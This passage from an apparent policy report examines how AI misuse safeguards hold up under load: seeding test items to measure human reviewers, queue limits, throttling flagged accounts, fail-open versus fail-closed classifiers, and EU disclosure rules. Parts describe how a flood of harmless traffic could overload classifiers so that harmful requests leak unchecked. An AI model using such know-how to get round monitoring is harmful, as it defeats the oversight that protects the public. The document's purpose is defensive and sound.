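A team can't tell from its own records how many harmful cases it wrongly cleared. Reid and colleagues suggest putting known-bad items into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The items can be made up, or they can be old cases that someone has already examined with plenty of time. With old cases, the team can compare the careful verdicts with what reviewers catch under a real workload to see which kinds of failure they miss when busy.

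Suppose the invented service seeds 200 harmful items on a quiet day and 200 more during the surge.

| | Quiet day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded items | 200 | 200 |
| Items that reviewers open | 200 | 58 |
| Items that they recognise as harmful | 180 | 46 |
| Share of opened items recognised | 90% | 79% |
| Share of all seeded items caught | 90% | 23% |

Most of the decline comes from items that nobody opened, which the service could fix with more reviewers or better ranking. The fall from 90% to 79% among opened items might mean that rushed reviewers make more mistakes, but with only 58 items, the margin of error on the 79% is about ten percentage points either way. To be sure, the service would need to seed more items during a surge than on a quiet day.

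Seeding can also give misleading results. If ten real weapons cases arrive each day and the developer adds 200 artificial ones in one day, weapons cases become 21 times as common that day, and reviewers may become better at spotting them. Adding ten a day for 20 days would distort the results less, but a three-day surge is too short for that. Artificial items must also look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

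Such tests would fill a gap in the research. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates how fatigue affects people who approve AI agents' actions and calls for a study that measures the effect in real reviewers. According to the paper, even a small pilot would probably produce the first measured fatigue curve for such reviewers. A developer that seeded items at several levels of load would collect similar data for misuse review.

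### Setting a limit before the queue overflows

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking signs of strain, such as how long items have waited in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each item and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

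Queue age gives an early warning. If flags and reviewers' shifts are spread evenly over the day at the invented service, reviewers are opening flags that have waited about 40 minutes one hour into the surge, and 17 hours by the end of the first day. Queue age would pass a two-hour limit less than three hours into the surge. Reporting review coverage also helps, because a team can keep queue age low by discarding old flags unread.

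Without a fixed limit, high request volume tends to lower review standards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a group of agents can increase its output until "reviewers skim, queues stall, or teams weaken the gate". The book recommends setting the size of the review queue together with the classifier's threshold.

An organisation that slows its own agents mostly inconveniences itself, but a public service would be slowing its customers. It could limit the damage by slowing only flagged accounts that are waiting for review. If it cut those accounts to five requests a day until a reviewer reached them, the user who sends 100 harmful requests a day and gets 14 answers during a week's wait would instead send 35 requests and probably get one answer or none. That user would also add about 34 flags to the queue instead of 686. Customers flagged by mistake would be slowed too,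 though this is better for them than a suspension. The limit would not stop someone with plenty of spare accounts, who would switch to another one.

### Fail open or fail closed?

A layer that is overloaded or down can let requests pass unchecked (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an Azure OpenAI filter that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response includes an error message, so a customer's software can detect the problem and withhold the answer. That helps a careful business protect its users, but someone misusing the service can ignore the message.

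The invented service's usual surge wouldn't overload its classifiers, because 19,000 extra harmful requests increase total traffic by only 0.2%. Overloading them would take millions of requests, which is extreme but possible. Anthropic attributed nearly 3 million exchanges on a single day to Alibaba.

Suppose someone adds 10 million harmless requests to the surge, and the classifier can check only 12 million of the day's 20 million. Suppose also that the unchecked requests are a random sample, and that 15% of harmful requests leak when the classifier doesn't run.

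| What the classifier does | Harmful requests that leak | Ordinary customers' requests refused because of the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with traffic | 400 | 0 |
| Fails open | 1,440 | 0 |
| Fails closed | 240 | 4 million |

Failing closed protects best against misuse, but it lets anyone who can send enough traffic shut out legitimate users. This kind of denial-of-service attack doesn't require a single harmful request. A company that is refusing 40% of its customers' requests may also decide to turn the classifier off, which would be worse than failing open for only some of the traffic.

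One compromise is to give every account an equal share of the classifier's capacity, so that a flood of requests from a few accounts mostly delays those accounts. Another, in a cascade of classifiers, is to fail closed only at the second stage. Anthropic's production probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, so if that classifier stopped working, refusing everything it should have checked would affect about 550,000 of 10 million ordinary requests. The probe itself should rarely be overloaded, since it reuses computation that the model has already done. A developer could also choose by subject, failing closed for virology and open for swearing.

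Human review can also fail open, by leaving flagged accounts active until someone reviews them, or fail closed, by suspending them automatically. In either case, the developer needs to switch a layer off during a load test and check that the stack behaves as planned. Anthropic's testers found software bugs that let harmful text through even though the classifiers had judged it correctly, and a bug in the code that handles overload could easily go unnoticed until the first real overload.

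### What do developers have to disclose?

Outsiders can rarely find out whether a company has done any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. It adds that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring.

In its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI expects automated and human monitoring to stop malicious users "within an acceptable time frame", before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The passage, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), doesn't give a number of hours or specify whether the standard applies during a surge, and neither does the company's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. The nearest thing to a published load test is still OpenAI's two-day enforcement trial for ChatGPT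 agent, for which it gave no traffic volume.

European rules require more, though mostly in general terms. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on the most advanced models, commits companies to assess risks throughout a model's life and keep a written framework. The framework must outline their safeguards, justify the level of risk they accept and identify who is responsible. The list of required contents doesn't mention review capacity, queue times or failing open.

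One of the chapter's opening principles comes closer. Under it, risk assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, partly because these can affect how well safeguards work. A regulator could reasonably read that as covering an overloaded classifier, although the drafters may have had other problems in mind.

Companies that sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. At a service with a seven-day backlog, a flag revealing such an incident could sit unopened for longer than either deadline.

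The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign the code can show compliance in other ways. The AI Office also has a capacity problem. The experts who led drafting the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

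One good reason for developers not to publish everything is that disclosing how many flags their reviewers can handle would tell attackers how large a flood of requests to send. But the AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, and the AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification for a set of safeguards with outside experts and publishing a redacted version. A developer could therefore give an auditor its reviewers' detection rates at each level of load, and tell the public only who ran the test and whether the safeguards passed.
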